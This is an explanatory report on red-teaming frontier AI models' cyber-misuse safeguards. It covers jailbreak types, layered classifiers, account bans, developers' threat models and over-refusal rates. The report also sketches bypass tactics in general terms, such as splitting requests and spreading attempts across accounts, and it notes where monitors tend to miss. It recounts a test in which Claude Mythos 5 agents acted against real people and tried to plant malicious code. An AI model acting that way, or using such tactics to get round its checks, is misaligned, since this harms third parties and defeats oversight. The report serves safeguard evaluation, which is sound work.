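# Testing frontier AI models for cyber-misuse jailbreaks: methods and results

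## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the bodies that test them

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, can find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. Most cybersecurity work is dual use, meaning that it can help both security staff who want to repair flaws and criminals who want to break in, so a developer cannot simply remove the subject from a model. Developers instead use safeguards, which include everything that limits misuse of a deployed model: training the model to refuse, automated systems that block responses, action against accounts, and rules about who may use what. A jailbreak, sometimes called a bypass, is a way of using the model that gets past these safeguards and obtains help the model should refuse. Red-teaming is an attempt by testers to defeat the safeguards, ideally before an attacker does.

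In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a jump in capability. By June it had put a model of the same class on general sale with new safeguards, and the US government responded to a reported jailbreak with export controls. This was the first use of such powers on an AI model, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. By September a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, had written working exploits for already-patched flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The test left out the browser's outer layer of protection.

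### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. For example, a phrasing might get a model to analyse one particular flaw but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder case, the minor jailbreak. The company deliberately sets its blocking systems to catch some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a request into that margin but no further, so the attacker gains very little even though the bypass technically succeeds.

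OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the document that sets out how the company tested the model, explains why universal jailbreaks are the most worrying. It argues that serious cyber help is agentic, meaning that the model works with tools over dozens or hundreds of turns. If an attacker needed a separate jailbreak at every turn, the quality of the work would fall and the cost would rise steeply. This argument seems right for long operations, but it is weaker where a single answer is enough to cause harm. For example, an unknown flaw in widely used software can do damage even if the jailbreak used to find it was narrow. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for such cases by letting an assessor raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if a single output is bad enough.

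Evaluators differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or just AISI), uses the term for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. OpenAI's definition is similar. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, defines it more strictly, as any prompt, script or harness (the software that drives a model) that lets a user work with the model as if its safeguards were absent. An attack that worked for most kinds of prohibited request but failed for a few would be universal under AISI's definition but arguably not under Anthropic's. A report of a universal jailbreak therefore does not necessarily contradict a report that none was found, because the two may use different definitions.

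This report does not count two related problems as jailbreaks. The first is prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or file misleads a model working for an innocent user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the adversary. The second is tricking a model into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it. Anthropic does not treat this as a cyber risk and publishes the prompts itself.

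### One request through the safeguards

Suppose a member of the public asks a chatbot for a working exploit against a company's server software. The first barrier is the model's refusal training. The developer has trained it on examples of requests to decline, so it may decline this one. But an intruder and a hired penetration tester can send the same words. They differ in who they are and whether the server's owner has given permission, and the model usually has neither piece of information. It has to rely on the conversation, which the user controls.

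If the model starts to comply, a classifier can still block the response. Classifiers are automated systems that monitor the conversation or the model's internal activity. Anthropic uses a two-stage system for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model, trained for the purpose, then assesses this traffic, and its output is combined with the probe's to determine whether to block. The design is based on Anthropic's earlier "constitutional classifiers", which were trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is and is not allowed. For the cyber version, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and added attacks from automated red-teaming systems. It gave more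 weight to long agentic tasks because it believes these are what make widespread abuse possible.

OpenAI built something similar for GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches a sensitive topic. If so, a slower "safety reasoner" places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. On Sol and Terra, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers while the model is writing. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the output to the user pauses until a separate check either blocks it or lets it continue. The fast classifier presumably runs first because having a second large model read every conversation in full would be slow and expensive. However, the more careful safety reasoner never examines conversations that the fast classifier misses.

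When a request trips Fable 5.1's classifiers, most interfaces send it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so a blocked request can still get an answer. Testers therefore have to check which model wrote an answer before counting it as a jailbreak.

Account enforcement is slower and relies on patterns across requests, since a single request for an exploit may be harmless but fifty attempts to chain exploits together are probably cause for concern. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then tighten the blocking, suggest that the user apply for verified access, withdraw the advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without affecting the business's other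 users. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable tier of models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that only show up across many requests.

Testers can easily overlook account bans. An attacker who needs several hundred failed attempts to find a jailbreak may be banned before finding one. Tests run from accounts that nobody will ban therefore provide some evidence about the classifiers, but less about how a real attacker would fare.

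A request to attack a server may come from a security firm hired to test it, and blocking that request hinders legitimate work. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both give wider access to defenders whose identity they have checked. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, permits some riskier dual-use work, but OpenAI still monitors use and blocks the most dangerous categories. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with the same weights (its learned parameters), but Mythos has looser safeguards and only vetted users get direct access to it. Verified accounts are worth stealing, so OpenAI requires individual members to switch on stronger account security to keep access to its most cyber-capable models.

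Whether a model refuses a request depends on the user's account as well as the wording, so a published test should state which access tier it used and which safeguards were running. Anthropic describes its approach as defence in depth, in which no single mechanism is perfect but the combination makes misuse very difficult. Developers often test one mechanism alone, however. OpenAI states that it runs its standard jailbreak evaluation on the model without the full production safeguards. A failure in that evaluation shows that refusal training failed, but the classifiers might still have blocked the answer.

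### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while safeguard tests measure whether a misuser can access that ability in the deployed product. Readers regularly confuse the two, which often appear in the same system card and sometimes come from the same evaluator.

Safeguards can obscure the results of a capability test. A model that refuses a task scores zero, as does a model that cannot do it, so the evaluator cannot distinguish the two from the score alone. AISI therefore runs models on cyber ranges (simulated networks built as targets) with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, which it can do as a trusted testing partner. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 explains that the aim is to see a model's maximum capability, and that the public cannot get the models in this configuration. In a safeguard test, the evaluator instead wants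 a configuration as close as possible to the product on sale, and the testers play the attacker.

AISI ran both a capability test and a safeguard test on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the capability test, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts. This result does not show whether a criminal with an ordinary subscription could get the same performance. That depends on the safeguards, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of the safeguard test.

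The incident behind AISI's August report happened in July, during a capability test for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the classifiers. Agents running on Claude Mythos 5 took action against real people and organisations on the open internet, and one tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms both test conditions and adds that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Nobody had jailbroken the model, though the incident could easily be mistaken for a safeguard failure. It is evidence about how a model behaves when it pursues a hard task with few restraints, and has almost no bearing on how well the public product resists misuse.

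A subtler version of the mistake is to run a capability test with the safeguards on and treat a low score as proof of safety. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across all its cyber capability evaluations and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over, so the results almost exactly matched Opus 4.8's. The company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8 (uplift is how far the help takes an attacker beyond the tools already available). That holds for a user who asks plainly. The benchmark tasks are undisguised, so the result shows only that the classifiers recognise prohibited work when it is requested openly. A determined attacker will disguise the work, and robustness against such attempts needs its own test, which Anthropic reports separately.

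Neither kind of test can replace the other. The capability result gives a rough upper limit on what an attacker could gain from a jailbreak, so a complete bypass of a weak model may matter less than a partial bypass of a strong one. More capable models are not necessarily better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a general science benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition covered models from 2025 and earlier, but AISI's explanation that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into defences probably still applies.

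### Who runs the tests

UK AISI is a government body, founded in 2023, that had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. It has no general right of access to models. Closed models run only on the developer's own servers, so AISI depends on the developer for access, which the developer can withhold. AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had no part in the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time Anthropic had left it out. Open-weight models can be downloaded and tested by anyone without permission.

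AISI publishes a good deal itself, including the report on its July incident, but its safeguard findings often reach the public through the developer. OpenAI's system card includes AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and a statement that AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones. The statement is fairly good evidence, because a company has little reason to invent something like that about its own product.

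The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce. It too depends on developers for access to closed models before release, and in June 2026 Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models together with their safeguards. CAISI sometimes publishes jointly with AISI, including an assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Less public evidence exists about its safeguard testing. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a developer's one-line summary of an evaluator's opinion, and it doesn't give the number of attempts or hours spent, so it is weaker evidence than a published test.

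FAR.AI is a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies how AI systems fail under attack. It has red-teamed safeguards at the invitation of developers, who control its access in those cases, and it also publishes its own research.

The private red teams are companies that developers bring in before a release. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, while a third firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker against the model. OpenAI gave four private organisations, which it did not name, more than a month with GPT-5.6 from 3 June 2026. They had grey-box access, meaning they could see some of the safeguards' internal workings, such as live classifier labels, that an ordinary attacker would not see. OpenAI prefers testers it has worked with over many launches because they already know its systems. The arrangement probably does find more weaknesses,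 but the developer chooses the testers, sets the terms of access and publishes the results in its own system card. When the testers are unnamed, outsiders cannot ask them whether the summary is fair.

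## Deciding which cyber requests a model should refuse

Getting a model to list the flaws in a program is a jailbreak only if the developer wanted the model to refuse. In cybersecurity that is often unclear, because the program's owner can use the same list to fix them. Before the test begins, someone therefore has to write down what the safeguards must prevent. Otherwise the developer can dismiss a bad result as permitted use, and a tester who wants publicity can present routine help as a breach.

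### Stating the requirement

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out five steps, the first of which is to state what the safeguards must prevent. The developer starts from a rule in its usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks, and turns it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. This makes the rule testable, since a user breaking a ban proves nothing about the safeguards. AISI says the statement should also name the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions behind it. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them as new jailbreaks appear, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI wants outside parties to produce or check some of the evidence.

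Developers worry about different attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reviewed its members' policies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and found that most focus on people with little skill. Members generally set no threshold for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though such groups may be able to do the most harm. Amazon's threshold describes someone in between, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. A jailbreak that takes a specialist two weeks to find matters a lot to a developer worried about organised crime, but may not to one worried about novices.

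Even with the attacker named, "must prevent" is too absolute, because no safeguard stops everyone. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) therefore addresses what to measure and what result is good enough to allow a release. It summarises a longer paper written with outside researchers, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which works through one possible answer. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attack, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep the set from the team building the safeguards so that the team can't tune the safeguards to it. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long they spend on evasion.

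Let *E(r)* be the total time, in days, that an attacker spends getting past the safeguards to have *r* harmful requests answered, and let *Q* be the number of requests the attacker would make per day on an unprotected model. Getting *r* answers takes *r/Q* days without safeguards and *r/Q + E(r)* days with them, and gives the attacker the same chance of success in both cases. For example, if an attack needs 100 answers at 10 a day and evasion takes 40 days in total, the safeguards lengthen the project from 10 days to 50. The developer combines this delay with estimates of how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a successful attack would do. This gives the expected harm, which the developer can compare with a limit set in advance.

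Most of those estimates are expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They designed it around a novice with less than $30,000 who works on an attack for more than two weeks. They warn that the argument is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or when the harm occurs before the developer can react. Some cyberattacks meet these conditions. Cautious assumptions can account for part of the uncertainty, but a test that is too cautious will raise false alarms and burden developers for no benefit.

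### OpenAI's threat model

OpenAI's published threat model for GPT-5.6 is more specific than a general ban on cyberattacks. OpenAI gives priority to three pathways that it considers potentially catastrophic:

- an intrusion into the control systems that run physical equipment, such as industrial plant
- a flaw in widely deployed software that lets an attacker run code remotely and that a worm could use to spread by itself
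- a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems

The company believes mid-tier states, cyberterrorist groups and criminal operations already want to carry out these attacks but lack some combination of skill, staff, equipment and money. It thinks GPT-5.6's improvements do not necessarily remove those obstacles, especially against well-defended targets.

A second concern, less dramatic and probably more common, is that moderately skilled people with few resources, alone or in small groups, may attack large numbers of weakly protected systems and exploit whichever ones they can break into. A test based only on the three catastrophes could miss this. A jailbreak that barely helps someone rob a central bank might still be valuable for attacking thousands of small firms with outdated servers.

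OpenAI's policy follows from these concerns. It allows cybersecurity education, debugging, automating a company's own security operations, and human-directed searches for flaws in code. It prohibits developing and indiscriminately deploying advanced malware, along with some dual-use work that would be dangerous if misused, such as long autonomous vulnerability research and chaining exploits against other people's live systems. The real-time blocking also covers large-scale autonomous vulnerability research and exploit-chain development, unless the user belongs to the trusted access programme.

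### Does a new jailbreak at every step raise the cost exponentially?

OpenAI's case for ranking universal jailbreaks above narrow ones rests largely on its claim that attackers would need exponentially more effort if they had to find a new jailbreak at every turn. The company gives reasoning for this but no measurements of how the effort grows, and "exponentially" seems too strong as a general claim.

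Suppose an operation has 50 steps and each step needs a separate jailbreak that takes an hour to find. Finding them all would take 50 hours, and the time grows linearly with the number of steps. This would deter many small groups, but a patient attacker could still do it.

The attacker's effort grows exponentially with the number of steps if a failure at one step destroys the progress made before it. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each step. If the attacker can retry a failed step without losing progress, 50 steps take about 56 attempts on average. If a single failure ends the whole operation, the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the attacker needs roughly 200 runs. With 100 steps, the attacker needs about 38,000 runs. The effort required depends on how much progress the attacker loses when the safeguards block a request.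 An account ban that wipes out a working session brings the attacker close to the exponential case, but an attacker who saves intermediate results and has a supply of fresh accounts is much closer to the linear one. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on its account enforcement at least as much as on its classifiers.

Attackers can also reduce the number of jailbreaks they need by splitting an operation into small requests that each look harmless. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe this tactic, request segmentation, in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They cite GTG-1002, an attack that Anthropic documented in 2025, as a real case. If an operation has 50 steps and only five trip the safeguards, the attacker needs five jailbreaks, or can do those steps by hand or with another model. Attackers presumably also learn as they go.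 A phrasing that worked at one step is a good starting point for the next, and if it keeps working with small changes, it is becoming a universal jailbreak.

The *E(r)* curve gives a way to check OpenAI's claim, which predicts that the curve will bend sharply upwards. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker spends a lot of time before the first answer and very little afterwards, so the curve jumps and then flattens. Separate jailbreaks of equal difficulty produce a straight line. However, Clymer and colleagues let their red-teamers attempt requests in any order. People will naturally take the easy ones first, which would bend the curve upwards even if no step made the next one harder, so a fair check would need to fix the order.

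OpenAI's ranking still makes sense if the attacker's effort grows only linearly, since an attacker develops a universal jailbreak once but has to develop narrow ones repeatedly. The ranking is most convincing for the control-system and banking pathways, which are long operations against defended targets. It is less convincing for the worm, where a single unknown flaw may be most of what a competent group needs. Finding that flaw may take many turns, but a narrow jailbreak might cover them all because they are the same kind of turn. A test built on this threat model should probably include some narrow jailbreaks aimed specifically at finding such a flaw.

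### Anthropic's four categories

OpenAI starts from scenarios, while Anthropic sorts activities by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic published its categories for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 and said the classifiers might change with experience.

| Category | Examples in the policy | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of physical processes, theft of data, evading security software | Block all of it |
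| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network after breaking in, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Research on publicly visible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
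| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, installing patches, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

The prohibited category includes some work that security teams regularly do, such as testing whether an intruder could evade their monitoring. Anthropic still blocks this work because it appears so often in real attacks and can do so much harm. The cyber classifiers do not cover some other activities, such as scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, and scraping websites. Getting a model to help with one of these would not count as a cyber jailbreak under this policy, though a separate classifier might cover the request.

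For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says that context separates legitimate use from harmful use, but the user supplies most of that context. Linder and colleagues gave three frontier models two requests for the same actions, collecting stored credentials and deleting logs. All three models refused one request and complied with the other because the preambles differed. In their paper, which AISI partly funded, they recommend judging a request by its technical content and ignoring its stated purpose. Anthropic's blanket block on high-risk work has a similar effect for ordinary users, since no claim of authorisation is supposed to lift it.

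The "large fraction" of low-risk requests that Anthropic blocks falls within its safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting more user frustration to miss fewer attacks.

Every harmless request that a developer blocks as part of its margin gives people another block to bypass. A developer with a wide margin may therefore collect more reports of successful bypasses than one with no margin, even if it protects the dangerous material better. Because a raw count would penalise caution, testers need to record what each bypass obtained and whether that was in the margin or in the core of what the policy forbids. This distinction was central to the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026.

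### One request under two policies

Linder and colleagues show how a request can become steadily more dangerous. A user gives the model a private codebase and asks for syntax errors, which doesn't help an attacker. If the user asks for security flaws instead, the answer contributes minimally to a possible attack. If the user also asks for an exploit for each flaw, the model is doing the main technical work. Finally, the user might tell the model to find vulnerable targets on the internet and run the exploits against them, which would automate nearly the whole attack.

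OpenAI and Anthropic would probably agree about the first and last versions. They differ on the search for security flaws. OpenAI considers how the search is run. It permits a person to look for flaws in some code with the model's help, but would block a large autonomous search by an ordinary user. Anthropic's decision depends on what the search finds. If other widely available models could find the same flaw, the request is low-risk. Otherwise it is high-risk and Fable 5 should not answer.

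OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies can classify the same work differently. Suppose a developer pastes in one program and asks for its flaws, and the model identifies a subtle one that no rival model can find. This looks like ordinary human-led work under OpenAI's policy but is a safeguard failure under Anthropic's. Now suppose an agent spends days searching hundreds of programs and reports only common mistakes. The scale and autonomy are grounds for blocking under OpenAI's policy, but each finding on its own falls into Anthropic's low-risk category.

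Scoring each model against its own developer's policy can make a comparison misleading. For example, a test might contain 100 requests, 20 of which ask for subtle flaws in a single program. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both answer those 20 and refuse the other 80, but only Anthropic's policy prohibits the 20, Anthropic's model has an attack success rate of 20% and OpenAI's has a rate of zero. The gap comes from how strict the policies are, not from how well the safeguards resist attack.

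Anthropic's rule is also harder to apply. The tester has to run the same search on other models to find out whether they can match the result. Those models keep improving, so an output that counted as a serious failure in July might be low-risk by December. The problem is harder for a classifier, which may have to decide before anyone knows what the search will find. OpenAI's rule is easier to check from a transcript, but it could let through a single very dangerous finding if a human had asked for it.

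A tester can get around some of this by using only requests that both companies forbid, such as writing ransomware. The comparison is then fair but leaves out dual-use work, where the decisions are hardest. Testers can also ignore the developers' policies and use a common list of attacker goals, as FAR.AI has done. A third option is to publish grades with each request, so that readers could rescore the results under whichever policy they preferred. Linder and colleagues' framework grades a request on how much of an attack it would complete, how harmful that attack would be, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Grades like these would be imprecise, since the experts sometimes disagreed about the expertise involved and based their estimates of legitimate use mostly on their own careers. Because each grade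 covers a single request, the grades would also miss an attack split across several requests.

### The cost of blocking harmless requests

A model that blocks every request mentioning security would get a perfect score on a jailbreak test that reports only blocked misuse, but defenders could not use it. Testers therefore also need to measure false positives, meaning harmless requests that the safeguards block, on the same model with the same settings.

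Even a small error rate can block many legitimate users because attackers are a small minority. Suppose a model receives a million cyber requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others stops 950 malicious requests and almost 20,000 legitimate ones, so about 95% of its blocks are mistakes. Widening the safety margin might catch some of the 50 malicious requests it missed, but catching each one could mean refusing thousands more legitimate users.

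The most detailed published refusal rates come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 requests, all from defenders, in a US student competition where teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. The models refused requests for system hardening most often (43.8%), followed by malware analysis (34.3%), and refused none for log analysis.

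The researchers detected refusals by matching text patterns, and they counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. They also treated every refusal as an error, which is reasonable for a sanctioned competition but does not match every policy. Anthropic now lists defensive configuration and malware reverse engineering as benign, so most refusals in those areas would be mistakes by its current standard. The models also refused 22.7% of vulnerability assessment requests, and Anthropic might intend some of those refusals today.

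Telling the models about the competition or the user's defensive role made them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. The two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, but when the researchers removed the authorisation language from the same tasks, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreak attempts. If so, training against a common trick made the models less useful to honest people who used the same words. The models are too old for these rates to describe current products, but the test is easy to repeat and would be more informative than listing more blocked attacks.

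Figures for current models are less complete. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases in a deliberately difficult evaluation set. This figure is recall, the share of bad cases flagged, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%. The company also says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and it acknowledges that they create friction for benign users. That comparison doesn't show how much of the additional blocked activity was legitimate work. For biology, OpenAI also reports how often its models avoided over-refusing benign test requests, which was 98.9% for Sol, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. Readers need the equivalent figure to judge a cyber safeguard.

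At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. That figure covers every subject and includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also includes millions of people who never ask about security, so a security engineer could trigger the safeguards far more often. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers versions up to Fable 5.2, warns users to expect frequent switches to a weaker model even on routine cybersecurity tasks. The checks also cover files and search results, so something in a codebase could trigger a block even if the user's question about it is harmless.

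The same page offers indirect evidence that Anthropic's false-positive rate was higher in cybersecurity than in some other categories. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output appears, but only in the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. The list covers biology, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its outputs, and does not include cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company has since reduced the number of harmless biology requests it blocks. In cybersecurity, however, it added a classifier in June 2026 that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

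## Choosing what to test, who tests it and how much they can see

Once a developer has written down what its safeguards must prevent, someone has to decide whether testers will attack the model alone, a single safeguard, or the whole product as a customer would use it. The AI Security Institute accepts evidence about individual components and about all the safeguards combined, but the two support different conclusions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to state which safeguards they tested, what kind of attacker they assumed and how much effort they allowed.

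### The model, one layer or the whole system

A test of the model alone measures its refusal training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, and the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The product's classifiers might have stopped many of the requests that Sol didn't refuse. Scores like these can also be noisy. OpenAI's general jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 reports the worst case over many attacks, so a single mistake by the automated grader can change the score. OpenAI calls the results directional rather than definitive.

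Testing one layer usually means running a classifier on a fixed set of conversations and counting how many it flags. This is easy to repeat and helps engineers find which part needs work. It cannot show what the other layers would have done, or whether harmful content can avoid that layer.

Only a test of the whole system can show whether attackers would get the help they want. In 2025 AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes configuration faults that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. A classifier can't block content it never receives, so testing the classifiers alone would have missed these faults.

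A good result for the whole system can hide a weak layer. In the biology tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), persistent experts got past the model's refusals, but the product still passed because the classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks.

### What a recall of 80.6% means

The recall figures for GPT-5.6's monitor, which combines the fast classifier and the safety reasoner, come from a test of that layer alone. The monitor flagged 80.6% of the harmful cybersecurity cases in the test set and 94.8% of the harmful biology cases. OpenAI built the set from borderline or plausibly high-risk cases in real traffic, from conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and from synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in traffic.

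A cyberattack's real chance of failing could be higher or lower than 80.6%. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the monitor probably catches a larger share of everyday misuse. The model may also refuse before the monitor has anything to block, and an account ban may end the attack later. But a real attacker can rewrite a blocked request and try again, which the fixed test cases don't capture.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many answers they need. Suppose each request independently has a 19.4% chance of getting past the monitor. An attacker who needs one answer and can try ten times will succeed about 88% of the time. An attacker who needs five requests to get through without any retries will succeed about 0.03% of the time. Both calculations are unrealistic because a disguise that worked once will probably work again, so the chances are not independent.

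OpenAI's more detailed figures suggest that the monitor's own checks are not independent either. For cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts, 79.8% on the model's output and 80.6% overall. If "overall" counts a case as caught when either check flagged it, independent checks would have caught about 95%. The actual figure is only 0.8 percentage points higher than for the output check alone, so the two checks seem to miss mostly the same cases. Combining them helped more in biology, where recall was 87.7% on prompts and 89.7% on output. Extra layers add less protection when they miss the same cases, and testers can detect this overlap only by running the same cases through every layer.

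The monitor's miss rate was nearly four times as high on the cyber cases as on the biology cases. The two test sets contain different cases, and one may be harder than the other, so the gap doesn't show that cyber misuse is four times as easy.

### Ordinary access and grey-box access

An ordinary attacker's request gets an answer, a refusal or a block. The attacker may lose the account after too many attempts, and has to guess which safeguard intervened and why, while testers with grey-box access have to guess much less.

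In the GPT-5.6 tests, AISI could see the safety reasoner's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before reaching a verdict), the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' labels in real time. The four private organisations, which began testing on 3 June 2026, could also see the chain of thought and the live labels, through a special connection that mirrored the product's behaviour. OpenAI mentions access to the exact policy wording only for AISI.

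AISI had more access in some respects when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. OpenAI provided prototypes and models with some guardrails removed, switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could examine the others, and disabled account bans. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave government testers a similar range of models, from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with internal documentation and live classifier scores.

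The term "grey-box" does not have a fixed meaning. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for limited access to the model's internals, such as its activations. Black-box testers see only the outputs, while white-box testers have full access and can retrain the model. That taxonomy was designed for capability tests, whereas the access OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 was to the internals of the safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, recommends a shared vocabulary. For now, a list of what the testers could see is more useful than the label.

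### How access changes the evidence

Testers with generous access can find jailbreaks more easily, so a jailbreak they find is weaker evidence that ordinary attackers could find one. If they search and find none, that is stronger evidence that the model is safe.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a reader thinks that a product's safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong against ordinary attackers. In a given period, testers with ordinary access would find a jailbreak in 50% of weak systems and 5% of strong ones. Grey-box testers would find one in 95% of weak systems and 60% of strong ones. After the test, the reader should update as follows:

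| Result of the test | Chance the safeguards are weak, after ordinary access | Chance the safeguards are weak, after grey-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak found | 91% | 61% |
| No jailbreak found | 34% | 11% |

The grey-box testers break even most strong systems, so their success only raises the chance that a system is weak from 50% to 61%. But they would almost certainly break a weak system, so their failure is good evidence that the system is strong.

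OpenAI said of AISI's 2025 work that malicious users without the same access and expertise would find some of the failures much harder to discover. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but it is probably true. However, if a jailbreak found with grey-box access leaks, or someone rediscovers it, an attacker may need only an ordinary account to use it. The universal jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 are therefore strong evidence that weaknesses existed, but weaker evidence about how soon criminals would have found them.

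Turning off account bans also makes the testers' work easier, but they can partly correct for this by counting how often the safeguards flag them. Towards the end of the 2025 work, AISI's testers triggered many flags while developing universal attacks, and OpenAI concluded that a real attacker would probably have been caught and banned. An attacker who spread the attempts across many accounts might have avoided a ban for longer.

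In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and internal teams had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. It added that someone would probably find one eventually. The total is hard to interpret as evidence because it combines groups that may have had very different access. AISI described its findings as interim results from a compressed testing window, and Anthropic released the model while AISI was still testing it.

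Time can limit a test as much as access does. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Failing to find a jailbreak in a few days might be only weak evidence that none exists, even if the testers could see everything. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators with access to safety classifiers learn about weaknesses that would help attackers if leaked, so developers have a legitimate reason to limit who gets that access.

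### Human testers and automated search

Expert testers can work out how a system fits together and look for assumptions that its designers got wrong. They can also judge whether an answer would be useful in an attack, which is a different skill from getting past a classifier. For Fable 5, AISI used cybersecurity experts alongside its manual and automated jailbreaking.

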